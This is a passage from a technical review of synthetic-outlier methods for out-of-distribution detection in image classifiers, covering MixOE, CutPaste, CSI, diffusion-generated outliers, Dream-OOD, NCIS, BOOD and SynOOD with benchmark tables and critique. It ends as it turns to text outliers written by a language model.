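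*Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes MixOE as training the network towards near-uniform predictions on mixtures, but this is true only when λ is small. MixOE is meant to make confidence fall linearly from 1 for the pure beagle to 1/20 for the pure bicycle, with a new breed somewhere in between.

### Unseen cars, birds and aircraft

The MixOE paper tests its method on datasets of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. The classes are deliberately narrow, so that a new species or model would clearly count as an outlier. For each dataset, the paper uses 90 to 200 classes for training and holds out 12 to 55 others as near outliers, repeating the random choice three times. Images from the other three datasets are the far outliers.

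The auxiliary outliers came from a large collection of web photographs. Before training, the researchers removed 491,000 images related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds, so that the training outliers would contain no information about the test. The table shows FPR95 on the held-out classes, averaged over the three splits.

| Method | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
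| Softmax score, no outliers | 78.6% | 43.9% | 67.2% | 77.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 79.9% | 47.5% | 69.0% | 78.6% |
| MixOE, linear | 72.5% | 37.0% | 61.5% | 73.3% |
| MixOE, cut | 70.5% | 31.1% | 59.8% | 73.3% |

Plain outlier exposure made near-shift detection slightly worse on all four datasets, although it worked very well on far outliers. With birds as training data, it lowered FPR95 on aircraft, cars and butterflies from 31% to 2%. This difference may be because the web images, in a two-dimensional map of the features, surrounded the far outliers but missed much of the region containing the unseen species. Mixtures covered more of that region.

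MixOE improved the results in every column and raised classification accuracy by about one point, but these are modest gains on a hard problem. The detector still accepted 73% of unseen birds as known species. On far outliers, the cut version missed 8%, compared with 2% for outlier exposure.

Most of this evidence concerns mixing training images with outside images, which is a weaker form of the view than mixing only training images with one another. The stronger form also helped against near outliers, but less, and it rarely helped against far ones. Combining ordinary mixup with ordinary outlier exposure worked less well than either idea suggests, lowering accuracy by up to 10%, apparently because inputs that the network represents alike received conflicting labels.

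*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, a 2026 conference paper by Regmi, retested MixOE with scene photographs as the auxiliary outliers and reported less favourable results. On unseen cars, MixOE lowered the softmax score's FPR95 from 58.2% to 42.0%. On unseen aircraft, FPR95 rose from 63.8% to 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 12 points between runs, although AUROC improved by 3 points. The choice of auxiliary images may matter a good deal.

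### Mixing inside the network

Blending pixels can go wrong in another way. Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, point out that a blend of two classes may happen to resemble a third known class. If training then labels the blend as an outlier, it damages the classifier. Their method, PROSER, therefore blends two images of different classes halfway through the network:

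h̃ = λφ_pre(xᵢ) + (1 − λ)φ_pre(xⱼ).

Here φ_pre stands for the first layers. The remaining layers process h̃ as if it came from an image, and the network learns to assign it to an extra "unknown" class. Because the early layers keep learning, these outliers change during training, unlike a blend of two fixed images.

Mixup labels an even blend of a beagle and a terrier as half of each class, while PROSER labels a similar blend entirely as an outlier. PROSER's label seems risky when λ, the beagle's share of the blend, is close to 1, because the network is then trained to classify an almost ordinary beagle as unknown. MixOE's soft label avoids this.

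PROSER also trains the "unknown" output on real images. The loss removes each image's correct class and trains the network to favour "unknown" among the remaining outputs. "Unknown" should then rank second on a familiar image and first on an unfamiliar one, where no known class fits well. Finally, Zhou and colleagues add a constant to the "unknown" output, chosen so that the network accepts 95% of validation images as known.

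PROSER reached an AUROC of 89.1% in 2021 with six CIFAR-10 classes as training data and the other four as outliers, compared with 83.1% for the best earlier method and 67.7% for the softmax score. With 20 classes from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, as training data and 180 others as outliers, PROSER reached 69.3%, the best earlier method 64.7% and the softmax score 57.7%. Classification accuracy hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues copied the comparison figures from earlier papers, so part of the gap between PROSER and the softmax score may come from the network. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-100, blending and the extra output each helped alone and worked better together, so the AUROC figures above don't measure the effect of blending alone.

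### Patches pasted in the wrong place

Blends of two classes are no use to a factory that has photographs of only one product. Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, designed an alteration for this case. They cut a small rectangle out of a normal image, sometimes rotate it or change its colours, and paste it back at a random place in the image. A network g then learns to tell the altered copy from the original, with the loss

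average of [ CE(g(x), 0) + CE(g(CutPaste(x)), 1) ] over normal images,

where CE is the cross-entropy. After training, they discard this two-way classifier and keep the features. They fit a Gaussian to the features of normal images and score a test image by its distance from the centre in standard units. The synthetic outliers therefore influence detection only through the features.

The test was MVTec, a set of photographs of 15 products and materials such as bottles, screws and carpet, with 60 to 391 normal training images for each. The outliers were real defects. Li and colleagues varied what filled the rectangle, which gives the most direct evidence that harder comparisons teach finer features:

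| Filling of the rectangle | AUROC on real defects |
|---|---|
| Plain grey | 71.3% |
| Average colour | 73.9% |
| Random colour | 76.1% |
| Local colours, disturbed | 77.8% |
| Patch from the same image | 90.9% |

A network can detect a grey rectangle without learning anything about bottles. A patch from the same image has the right colours and texture, so the network must detect that the pattern doesn't continue across the patch's edge. Adding long thin patches, which look more like scratches, as a third class raised AUROC to 95.2%.

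The pasted patches also don't look much like real defects. When Li and colleagues mapped the network's features, images with pasted patches had almost no overlap with images of real defects, yet the network separated both from normal images. As a further test, they pasted digits, hearts and ellipses onto the products, and the network detected these with an average AUROC of 98.3%.

When Li and colleagues treated one CIFAR-10 class as normal and the other nine as outliers, CutPaste reached only 69.4%, while a network trained to predict how far an image had been rotated reached 91.3%. On the factory defects, rotation prediction did worse than CutPaste, reaching 73.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that a network learns about whole objects from rotation and about regular patterns from CutPaste. If so, the "detailed features of normality" it learns depend on which details the alteration disturbs.

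Pretraining also provides much of the benefit of CutPaste. A network pretrained on ImageNet, without synthetic outliers, detected the defects with an AUROC of 94.5%, and further training with CutPaste raised this to 96.6%. When Li and colleagues used features from an earlier layer, CutPaste training raised the AUROC only from 96.8% to 97.1%.

### Rotated copies as negatives

Tack, Mo and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, contrasting shifted instances, in *CSI* (2020). It builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network, without class labels, to give similar feature vectors to two versions of the same image and dissimilar ones to different images.

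Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, sim(z, z′) = z·z′ / (‖z‖‖z′‖). For an image x with a matching version x₊, the positive, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(z(x), z(x₊))/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z(x), z(x′))/τ) ],

where the sum runs over the positive and all the other images in the batch, the negatives. The constant τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. Suppose τ is 0.5, the positive has similarity 0.9, and there is a single negative with similarity 0.8. The loss is then about 0.60. Moving the negative to similarity 0 lowers it to 0.15.

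In ordinary contrastive learning, the two versions of an image are random crops with random flips and colour changes. Rotations usually do harm there, because training would teach the network to ignore which way up an object is. Tack and colleagues used rotations the other way round, as negatives:

1. Turn every photograph in the batch by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and treat the four results as four different images.
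2. Make two random versions of each by cropping, flipping and changing colours.
3. Apply the contrastive loss, with the two versions from the same photograph and the same rotation as positives and everything else as negatives.
4. Add a small classifier that predicts the rotation, and add its cross-entropy to the loss with equal weight.

A batch of 32 photographs gives 32 × 4 × 2 = 256 versions. Each version has one positive and 254 negatives, six of which are rotated copies of the same photograph. These six share its content, colours and background, so they are probably the hardest to push away.

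The detection score starts from two quantities. The first is the cosine similarity between the test image and its nearest training image, and the second is the length of the test image's feature vector:

s(x) = max over training images xₘ of sim(z(xₘ), z(x)) × ‖z(x)‖.

A high value means a normal image, so the novelty score is its negative. Tack and colleagues found that normal images tend to have longer vectors, and they attribute this to the contrastive loss. This explanation is incomplete because the loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores length. However, a gradient step on such a loss is at right angles to the vector, which tends to lengthen it. Training may therefore lengthen the vectors of familiar images as a side effect.

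The full score also uses the rotations. The detector rotates the test image by each of the four angles, compares each copy with training images rotated by the same angle, puts the four results on a common scale and adds them up. It then adds the rotation classifier's output for the correct angle of each copy, on the assumption that the classifier will be less sure which way up an unfamiliar object should be. The researchers also averaged all scores over random crops and colour changes.

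### What CSI achieved in 2020

The scores below are AUROCs from the original paper. In the one-class tests, the detector trains on a single class and the other classes are outliers. In the remaining tests, it trains on all of CIFAR-10 without labels.

| Training data | Outliers | Best earlier method | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CIFAR-10 class | Other nine classes | 90.1% | 94.3% |
| One of 20 groups of CIFAR-100 classes | Other groups | 79.8% | 89.6% |
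| One of 30 ImageNet classes | Other 29 classes | 85.7% | 91.6% |
| All of CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 82.3% | 89.2% |
| All of CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| All of CIFAR-10 | Blends of CIFAR-10 images | 70.0% | 79.3% |

The gain is much larger on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10, than on house numbers, where there was little left to improve. The outliers in the last row are mixtures of training images, and CSI never trains on such mixtures. Learning from rotations helped CSI detect them, but they were still the hardest outliers for it to detect.

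By 2022, the pretrained detectors that Mirzae and colleagues tested had outscored CSI on the first test in the table. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares CSI with newer methods on six sets of mostly far outliers. With CIFAR-10 as training data and one type of network, CSI's average FPR95 was 37.6%, worse than the 26.7% of the energy score on an ordinary classifier. With another type of network, CSI did better, at 23.2% against 31.0% for the energy score.

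An experiment in the original paper supports the view better than any of these comparisons. On one-class CIFAR-10, contrastive learning without rotations had an AUROC of 87.9%. Adding rotated copies as positives lowered this to 76.5%, while the full CSI method, which uses the same copies as negatives, raised it to 94.3%. Since both methods used the rotated copies, training on more varied images can't explain the gain.

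Tack and colleagues also tested the two parts of the training loss separately. Contrasting images with rotated copies gave 91.6%, classifying the rotation without any contrastive loss gave 88.6%, and combining the two gave 94.3%. The parts seem to teach the network somewhat different things. However, each version used the score designed for its own loss, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better features from that of better scoring.

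Another of their experiments helps to separate these. They used the fully trained network with only the simple score s(x), on a single upright version of each image, and got 91.3%. So training with rotations added at least 3 points to the 87.9%, and the more elaborate scoring added another 3. That scoring takes more computation, because the detector has to process every test image at four angles and with several random crops.

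It is less clear that the features are finer in general. Tack and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features to identify the CIFAR-10 classes, and its accuracy was 90.5% without rotated negatives and 90.2% with them. The network had learned something useful for detecting outliers but not for telling the classes apart. Rotation was also the best of six transformations on CIFAR-10 but worsened results on textures, which have no natural orientation.

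CSI can also use class labels. The labelled version treats each combination of class and rotation as a separate class, so an upright cat and a cat on its side belong to different classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, this raised AUROC from 85.8% with ordinary training to 90.5%. Averaging the detector's predictions over the four rotations raised it to 92.2%.

### Disrupting the pixels that define a class

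Rotation and pasting alter an image without regard to what it shows. In a photo of a dog on a lawn, a pasted patch may cover the dog's head or just some grass. Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, proposed ASCOOD, which mainly alters the object rather than the background. It uses the classifier itself to find the pixels that matter to its prediction.

For a training image x of class c, the method computes the gradient

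G = ∂z_c/∂x,

which measures how much a small change in each pixel would raise the output z_c for the correct class. Pixels on the object usually have larger gradients than pixels in the background. The outlier is

x′ = x + αG,

with α large enough to ruin the object. Where backgrounds are strongly tied to classes, the method keeps only the largest entries of G and sets the rest to zero, so that the background stays intact. The classifier then learns to spread its probability evenly on x′, as in outlier exposure.

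Adding the gradient to an image of a beagle, for example, should raise the network's "beagle" output even as it destroys the dog's features. For small α, the class output rises by about α‖G‖². This approximation holds only for small steps, so the output may not still be higher at an α large enough to destroy the object. Regmi tested the idea by comparing it with subtracting the gradient, which damages the image just as much but should lower the class output, and with shuffling the important pixels.

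| Outliers | Cars, FPR95 | Cars, AUROC | Aircraft, FPR95 | Aircraft, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax score) | 58.2% | 87.1% | 63.8% | 80.5% |
| Shuffled pixels | 63.8% | 85.4% | 48.0% | 83.9% |
| Gradient subtracted | 60.2% | 86.3% | 50.2% | 83.6% |
| Gradient added | 40.8% | 91.9% | 47.9% | 89.8% |

The test outliers are again unseen models of car and aircraft. On cars, destroying the class-defining pixels by shuffling or subtraction did slightly worse than using no outliers. Only the third method helped, which also uses the gradient to make altered images that the network should accept. On aircraft, all three methods had about the same FPR95, but adding the gradient gave an AUROC about 6 points higher. An altered copy seems to help only if the current network would otherwise accept it.

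Part of ASCOOD's gain comes from standardizing each feature vector before the last layer, which is separate from its use of outliers. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Every vector then has the same length, so the network can't become more confident just by producing longer ones. Without this step, FPR95 on cars was 54.9% instead of 40.8%. AUROC was still 90.2%, so the outliers probably account for more of the gain on that measure.

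Regmi compared ASCOOD with more than 30 other methods. On unseen cars, it did slightly better than MixOE (40.8% against 42.0%, where lower is better) without the outside photographs that MixOE used. When trained on ImageNet-100 and tested on similar classes, ASCOOD had an AUROC of 83.9%, compared with 83.3% for a method that generates whole outlier images.

ASCOOD's largest gain was on Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds mostly appear on water and land birds on land. A classifier can do well on it by using the background, but may then classify any picture of a lake as a water bird. ASCOOD trains the network not to favor any class on images such as a lake with a ruined bird. On outliers with a familiar background and no familiar bird, its FPR95 was 11.4%, compared with 60.4% for the softmax score and 31.7% for the best competing method. MixOE's was 42.1%, possibly because pasting or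 blending also damages the background.

### Backgrounds as outliers

Ye and colleagues go further and use only the background. Pictures of new kinds of objects often have familiar surroundings, such as branches, grass or sky. If a classifier has learned to respond to branches because birds sit on them, it may be confident about any picture with branches.

Many image networks compute a grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image, and average them before classifying. Ye and colleagues apply the classifier to each region's vector separately, without cutting anything out of the image. They count a region as background if the classifier gives the correct class a probability below a threshold δ. They set δ to 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and to 0.01 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have 100 each. These are the probabilities of guessing the correct class at random.

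They then continue training with the extra loss

average of max(‖zⱼ‖ − μ, 0) over background vectors zⱼ,

which shortens any background vector longer than μ. Shorter vectors produce smaller class outputs, and an image made up mostly of background should then get a high energy score.

This worked well on the far-outlier tests. It lowered the average FPR95 of the energy score from 69.4% to 35.2% with CIFAR-100 as training data, and from about 60% to 33.4% with ImageNet-100, where VOS had 57.9% and NPOS 36.1%. The results were best on photographs of scenes, which share their backgrounds with the training images. On textures, which don't, the method's FPR95 was 30.0% with an additional clipping step, compared with 8.0% for an older contrastive method.

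Ye and colleagues say that their method works mainly on outliers that resemble the training data. In their tests, though, the outliers were scenes, textures, plants and house numbers, so the resemblance was in the surroundings. For an unseen breed of dog on a lawn, the method would weaken the response to the lawn, but the dog would still produce much the same features as the known breeds.

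## The view that outliers must look like real novelty

Pasting and blending leave marks on an image that a photograph of a new object wouldn't have. A pasted patch has a hard edge, and a beagle blended with a bicycle shows two half-transparent objects. A network can separate such images from normal ones by these marks alone, and training then does little to teach it about dogs. For example, the two-way loss in VOS is log(1 + exp(−s)) for an outlier with output s. The size of its gradient is 1/(1 + exp(s)), which is 0.5 at s = 0 but below 0.007 at s = 5. If the marks alone push every synthetic outlier to s = 5, training nearly stops.

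Mirzae and colleagues argue that networks learn such artefacts as shortcuts and then miss what makes a real outlier different. For example, the classifier memorised the noise in the noisy copies that Hendrycks and colleagues tried. Outliers should therefore be clean, varied and different from normal data in meaning. For a classifier of dog breeds, the best outliers would be sharp pictures of dogs that belong to none of the breeds. A network could reject these only by learning what separates one breed from another, which it must also learn to reject a Shiba Inu.

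Vectors sampled in feature space have no pasted edges, but nobody can tell by looking at one whether a real input could produce it. Karzanov and Detyniecki, who sample feature vectors themselves, concede that real anomalies can have a structure that samples from a Gaussian lack. In *Dream the Impossible* (2023), a year after Du proposed VOS, Du, Sun and colleagues add that images contain fine detail that feature vectors leave out.

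### A diffusion model stopped early

Mirzae and colleagues make their outliers with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images. In training, they add Gaussian noise of strength σ to a normal image x₀, which gives a noisy image x. A network s(x, σ) then learns to estimate the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy images. It points in the direction in which x would become more probable. The loss is

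average of λ(σ) × ‖s(x, σ) + (x − x₀)/σ²‖² over normal images and noise strengths,

where λ(σ) balances the different strengths. The loss is lowest when s points from the noisy image back towards clean ones. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and follows the estimated score in many small steps.

The whole method has three stages:

1. Train the diffusion model on normal images only, and stop before its images are as good as they could be. Mirzae and colleagues judge this by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower when the two sets are more alike. They stop at about 40 for small images and about 200 for large ones, and detection depends a good deal on this choice.
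2. Take an image network pretrained on ImageNet, freeze its first six layers and add a small layer with two outputs. Train the rest to tell real normal images from generated ones.
3. Discard the added layer and store the features of all normal training images. The novelty score of a test image is the sum of its squared distances to the k nearest stored vectors, with k = 2 working about as well as any other value.

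The generated images therefore affect detection only by changing the features, as in CutPaste.

### Why not stop a GAN early?

Some GANs generate better images than diffusion models, so the choice needs a reason. Mirzae and colleagues start from the usual loss for diffusion models, which is an upper bound on the average of −log p(x) over real images, where p is the density of the generated images. If q is the density of the real ones, then

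average of −log p(x) over real images = KL(q ‖ p) + H(q).

The entropy H(q) doesn't depend on the generator, so if the bound is tight, lowering the loss brings p closer to q. A model stopped late in training should then produce images that are almost normal.

A GAN's loss also measures a distance between the two distributions, but only when the discriminator is the best possible one for the current generator. In practice, training alternates between the two networks, and the discriminator never quite reaches that optimum. Image quality can then go up and down during training, so an early stop may come when quality is low. An earlier method, OpenGAN, uses a small set of real outliers to decide when to stop, but much of the purpose of generating outliers is to avoid needing real ones. When Mirzae and colleagues tracked the fidelity and variety of generated images, both rose steadily for the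 diffusion model and fluctuated or fell for the GANs.

Those measurements are more convincing than the derivation. KL(q ‖ p) is large when the generator fails to produce some kind of real image, but it is not very sensitive to what else the generator produces. Suppose half of its output were perfect normal images and the other half random patterns. The density p would be at least q/2 everywhere, so the divergence would be at most log 2, about 0.69, which is tiny for images with thousands of pixel values. Yet half of these "near outliers" would be normal images, and the other half would be very far from the data. A small divergence therefore guarantees neither that individual images are close to the data nor that they are outside it.

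### Aircraft, cars and blood cells

The test uses four datasets whose classes are naturally similar. Each class in turn is treated as normal and the others as outliers. The table gives AUROC, again with PANDA, MSAD and Transformaly for comparison.

| Dataset | PANDA | MSAD | Transformaly | Early-stopped diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 77.7% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 88.7% |
| Car models | 87.6% | 85.7% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
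| White blood cells | 87.4% | 83.6% | 85.1% | 91.2% |
| Weather scenes | 81.5% | 85.9% | 94.3% | 97.0% |

The gains over Transformaly, which has the same type of network, are between 2.7 and 6.1 points. Mirzae and colleagues' lead over the best earlier detector in each row of this test is between 2.7 and 4.7 points, though they put their lead at roughly 8.

The outliers themselves had a larger effect. Training on them raised AUROC by 8.1 points on blood cells and 10.5 points on weather, from 83.1% and 86.5% with the same pretrained network and no generated images. Images from other generators helped less and sometimes made detection worse. Blood cells are perhaps the fairest of the four tests, because the photographs used for pretraining are unlikely to have included blood cell classes.

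On MVTec's factory defects, the generated outliers raised AUROC only from 82.5% to 86.4%. PatchCore, which uses no synthetic outliers, reached 99.6%, and CutPaste with a pretrained network had reached 96.6%. A scratch changes a small part of an otherwise perfect product, while an unfinished diffusion model probably makes slight errors across the whole image. Synthetic outliers for this kind of defect should look normal almost everywhere, and images with CutPaste's crude patches come closer to that.

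### Changing the class name instead of the words

Training a new diffusion model for every task takes a lot of computation, and small datasets may not have enough images to train one. Several later methods instead use Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model pretrained on 5 billion captioned pictures. It converts a prompt into vectors and generates an image to match them. The images are sharp, so any novelty has to come from the prompt.

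Writing such a prompt is hard, because it would have to describe a thing that nobody has seen. Du and colleagues avoid words and alter the vector that stands for the class name. Their method, Dream-OOD, has four steps:

1. Train an image encoder whose features line up with the vectors of the class names. For an image with feature vector z, scaled to length one, the loss is −log [ exp(T(y)·z/t) / Σ exp(T(c)·z/t) ]. Here T(y) is the vector for the correct name, the sum runs over all class names c, and t is a constant.
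2. Sample outlying vectors in this space in the same way as NPOS, by taking small random steps from the edge of the data.
3. Put each vector in place of the class name in a prompt such as "a high-quality photo of a …" and let Stable Diffusion generate the image. Du and colleagues made 1,000 images per class.
4. Train the classifier with VOS's loss, with the generated images as outliers.

With ImageNet-100 as training data, the average FPR95 over plants, textures and two sets of scenes was 38.8%, compared with 44.0% for NPOS and 49.0% for VOS. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 40.3%, 46.7% and 74.0%. Using 300,000 real web images as the outliers for CIFAR-100 gave a worse FPR95, 54.3%, but a slightly better AUROC, 91.3% compared with 90.2%.

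Du and colleagues also kept the image generator and changed only the source of the vectors:

| Source of the vectors | ImageNet-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of 900 other ImageNet classes | 87.8% | 49.9% |
| Class name plus random noise | 89.9% | 45.3% |
| Class name plus learned noise | 91.5% | 48.1% |
| Midpoint of two class names | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Dream-OOD | 92.0% | 40.3% |

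The pictures of 900 real categories in the first row are clean, varied and different in meaning, and they look more like real novelty than anything else in the table. Yet they gave the worst results, which counts against the view. On ImageNet-100, the detector did worse than the plain energy score (89.5%). Most of these categories are probably too far from the 100 known classes to help much. Midpoints have the opposite problem, because Stable Diffusion often turns them into ordinary pictures of a known class. Looking like a real object doesn't seem to be enough unless the outlier is also close to the training data.

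### A curved model of each class

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found two weaknesses in Dream-OOD. Its image encoder is separate from Stable Diffusion, so a vector at the edge of the classes in the encoder's space may lie well inside or far outside them in Stable Diffusion's. Dream-OOD's space also favours round, compact classes, but nothing suggests that the prompts that produce normal images form such a shape.

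Their method, NCIS, works directly with the vectors that Stable Diffusion accepts. For each training image, it starts from the vector of the class name and adjusts that vector so that the model is better at removing noise from the image. Three adjustments are enough to capture something of the image without moving the vector far from its starting point.

NCIS then learns the shape of each class. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates and those for one class lie along the curve x₂ = x₁². The map

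(x₁, x₂) → (x₁, x₂ − x₁²)

straightens the curve, because the second coordinate becomes zero for every point on it. The map preserves area, and adding x₁² back reverses it. NCIS chains many steps of this type, with a learned function that depends on the class in place of x₁². Training pushes some of the output coordinates towards zero for all images of the class. Since every step preserves volume, the network can't succeed simply by shrinking everything.

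A Gaussian is a more reasonable description of the class in the straightened space. NCIS samples from the Gaussian's tail, where the coordinates that should be near zero are not. It then runs the map backwards and gives the resulting vector to Stable Diffusion to generate an image. GCOS also looks for outliers in directions where the data hardly vary, but its directions are straight. The images from NCIS are recognisably related to their class. Doorenbos and colleagues show a boot with a leopard print in place of a leopard, and a hamster made of green clay.

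With CIFAR-100 as training data, NCIS lowered the average FPR95 to 10.8%, from 40.3% with Dream-OOD. Experiments with fewer generated images show where the gain came from. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so Stable Diffusion's much larger images must be shrunk before training. "Nearest" resizing copies single pixels, while "bilinear" resizing averages neighbouring ones.

| Resizing | Outliers | Average FPR95 |
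|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Dream-OOD's space, NPOS sampling | 48.8% |
| Bilinear | Dream-OOD's space, NPOS sampling | 33.5% |
| Bilinear | Dream-OOD's space, linear model | 29.5% |
| Bilinear | Stable Diffusion's space, linear model | 20.2% |
| Bilinear | Stable Diffusion's space, curved model | 18.6% |
| Either, at random | Stable Diffusion's space, curved model | 12.8% |

The way the images are shrunk accounts for 21 of the 36 points between the first row and the last. Working in Stable Diffusion's own space contributed 9 points, and the curved model the paper is named after contributed less than 2.

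Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that the detectors rely more on low-level image statistics than on meaning. Presumably the network had learned to recognise the traces of one kind of resizing, which the test outliers didn't share. This supports the first half of the argument, that detectors take shortcuts, but weakens the second half, because photorealistic images also carry artefacts that people can't see. Resizing at random removes one shortcut, but there may be others that nobody has looked for.

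### Pushing features across the class boundary

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, kept Dream-OOD's text-aligned space and changed how to find the outliers in it. Dream-OOD looks for places where the training data thin out. BOOD goes to the boundary between two known classes, which it finds by moving a training image's features z in repeated steps:

z ← z + α × sign(gradient of the classification loss).

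Each step raises or lowers every coordinate by the same small amount α, in whichever direction makes the correct class less likely. The number of steps needed to change the classifier's prediction measures how close the image is to the boundary. BOOD keeps the 5% of features that need the fewest steps, moves them across the boundary, and then takes two more steps. Stable Diffusion turns the results into images. With too many extra steps, a beagle's features could become those of an ordinary terrier.

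The choice of images to push made a large difference. On CIFAR-100, pushing features of randomly chosen images gave an average FPR95 of 44.3%, compared with 10.7% for the full method. When Liao and colleagues chose images near the boundary but did not push their features, FPR95 was 99.6% and AUROC only 7.8%. The "outliers" in that experiment were ordinary pictures of the known classes, so the detector learned to reject normal images and accept almost everything else. This could hardly have happened if the network had separated real from generated images by traces of the generator alone, so it must have responded to content too.

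The table gives FPR95 for classifiers trained on CIFAR-100. Places365, LSUN and iSUN are sets of scene photographs.

| Method | House numbers | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPOS | 11.1% | 79.1% | 56.3% | 51.7% | 35.2% | 46.7% |
| Dream-OOD | 58.8% | 70.9% | 24.3% | 1.1% | 46.6% | 40.3% |
| NCIS | 14.4% | 8.7% | 21.7% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| BOOD | 5.4% | 40.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 5.1% | 10.7% |

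NCIS and BOOD have almost the same average, but NCIS was far better on Places365 and BOOD was far better on LSUN, though both datasets contain scenes. If both methods had taught the network what the CIFAR-100 classes look like, one would expect their results to agree more. The training may also differ, since the NCIS paper reports 250 passes through CIFAR-100 and the Dream-OOD paper reports 100.

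On ImageNet-100 the improvements were much smaller. NCIS had an average FPR95 of 33.9% and BOOD 35.4%, compared with Dream-OOD's 38.8%. On textures, these three image-based methods had between 44.8% and 54.0%, far worse than NPOS's 9.0%.

House numbers, scenes and textures are all far shift for CIFAR-100, so these results don't test the view's main claim, that realistic outliers help with subtle novelty. Karzanov and Detyniecki criticise the field for relying on such tests, because a new animal among known ones is harder to detect and more likely to cause a failure in practice.

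### Repainting the training images

Dream-OOD generates each image from random noise, so the background is new as well as the object. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), which introduced the method SONA, gives this as the reason Dream-OOD does well on far outliers but struggles with near ones. A detector easily tells a gazelle from a bird, but may confuse it with a leopard because both stand in grassland. SONA therefore starts from training images, keeps the features that are irrelevant to the class and changes those that define it.

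Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a similar idea in a method called SynOOD. For a photograph of a panda, it works as follows:

1. A language model that accepts images lists what else is in the picture, such as bamboo, a tourist, leaves and a railing.
2. An inpainting model, a version of Stable Diffusion that repaints existing pictures, adds noise to the photograph and removes it again with this list as the prompt. The noise is only partial, so the layout and style survive while bamboo or leaves take the panda's place.
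3. An ordinary ImageNet classifier computes the energy of the new image. SynOOD uses the gradient of the energy to adjust the noise, and repaints the picture three times in all.

The gradient's role is a little unclear. Li and colleagues describe the repeated steps as moving the image away from its main object, but their formula, as printed, lowers the energy, which makes the image look more familiar to the classifier. The prompt could remove the panda while the gradient holds the result near the boundary. Among their examples, lipsticks become flowers in the same setting, and a cheeseburger is separated into its ingredients, though it is debatable whether the result is still a cheeseburger.

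The images then serve to fine-tune CLIP, the network pretrained on pictures and captions. SynOOD builds on NegLabel, an existing detector that compares an image with the names of the known classes and with about 11,000 "negative labels", words for other things. Its score for normality is

S(x) = sim(x, known names) / [ sim(x, known names) + sim(x, negative labels) ],

where sim adds up CLIP's similarities between the image and all the words in the list. SynOOD matches each generated image with its closest negative label. It trains an extra layer on the image side to bring the two together and separately adjusts the vectors of about half the negative labels. The table shows FPR95 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as training data; CSP and AdaNeg are two other detectors based on CLIP.

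| Method | Plants (iNaturalist) | SUN scenes | Places scenes | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| AdaNeg | 0.6% | 9.5% | 34.3% | 31.3% | 18.9% |
| CSP | 1.5% | 13.7% | 29.3% | 25.5% | 17.5% |
| SynOOD | 1.6% | 20.5% | 12.1% | 22.9% | 14.3% |

SynOOD improved on NegLabel by 11 points on average, all of it from Places and textures. Its lead over CSP was 3 points.

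To isolate the effect of the repainting, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on images that a diffusion model made from the negative labels alone. These realistic pictures of other things, like those of the 900 categories in the Dream-OOD experiment, lowered the average FPR95 only from 25.4% to 21.9%. The repainted photographs lowered it to 14.3%, so the outliers that stayed close to particular training images again helped most.

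SynOOD's results are weaker on near shifts. On three sets of objects that resemble the ImageNet classes, its AUROC was 77.6%, compared with 75.5% for NegLabel, and it accepted 72% of the outliers at the FPR95 threshold. A classifier trained on all of ImageNet with varied image distortions but no synthetic outliers, and scored with a post-hoc method, reached 82.2%. SynOOD used only 50,000 ImageNet photographs for fine-tuning, which may explain part of the difference. On far outliers, SynOOD's FPR95 was 17.1%, compared with 25.7% for NegLabel, so images designed to lie near the boundary helped more with far outliers than with near ones.

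*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) applies the same approach to object detection. It uses Stable Diffusion to generate outliers for driving scenes and a second model to draw boxes around them. The detector learns "unknown object" as one more class, so it marks a strange object on the road instead of treating it as background.

### Outliers written by a language model

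Text has no simple counterpart to rotating an image or pasting a patch into it, so a generator is attractive for making text outliers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had the language model Llama 3 write the outliers. For near outliers, they prompted it with examples of normal texts and requested texts from the same domain but a different class. For far outliers, such as maths problems, the model wrote a few examples, then used them as a pattern for the rest. The researchers filtered out texts that were invalid, repetitive, or much too long or short.

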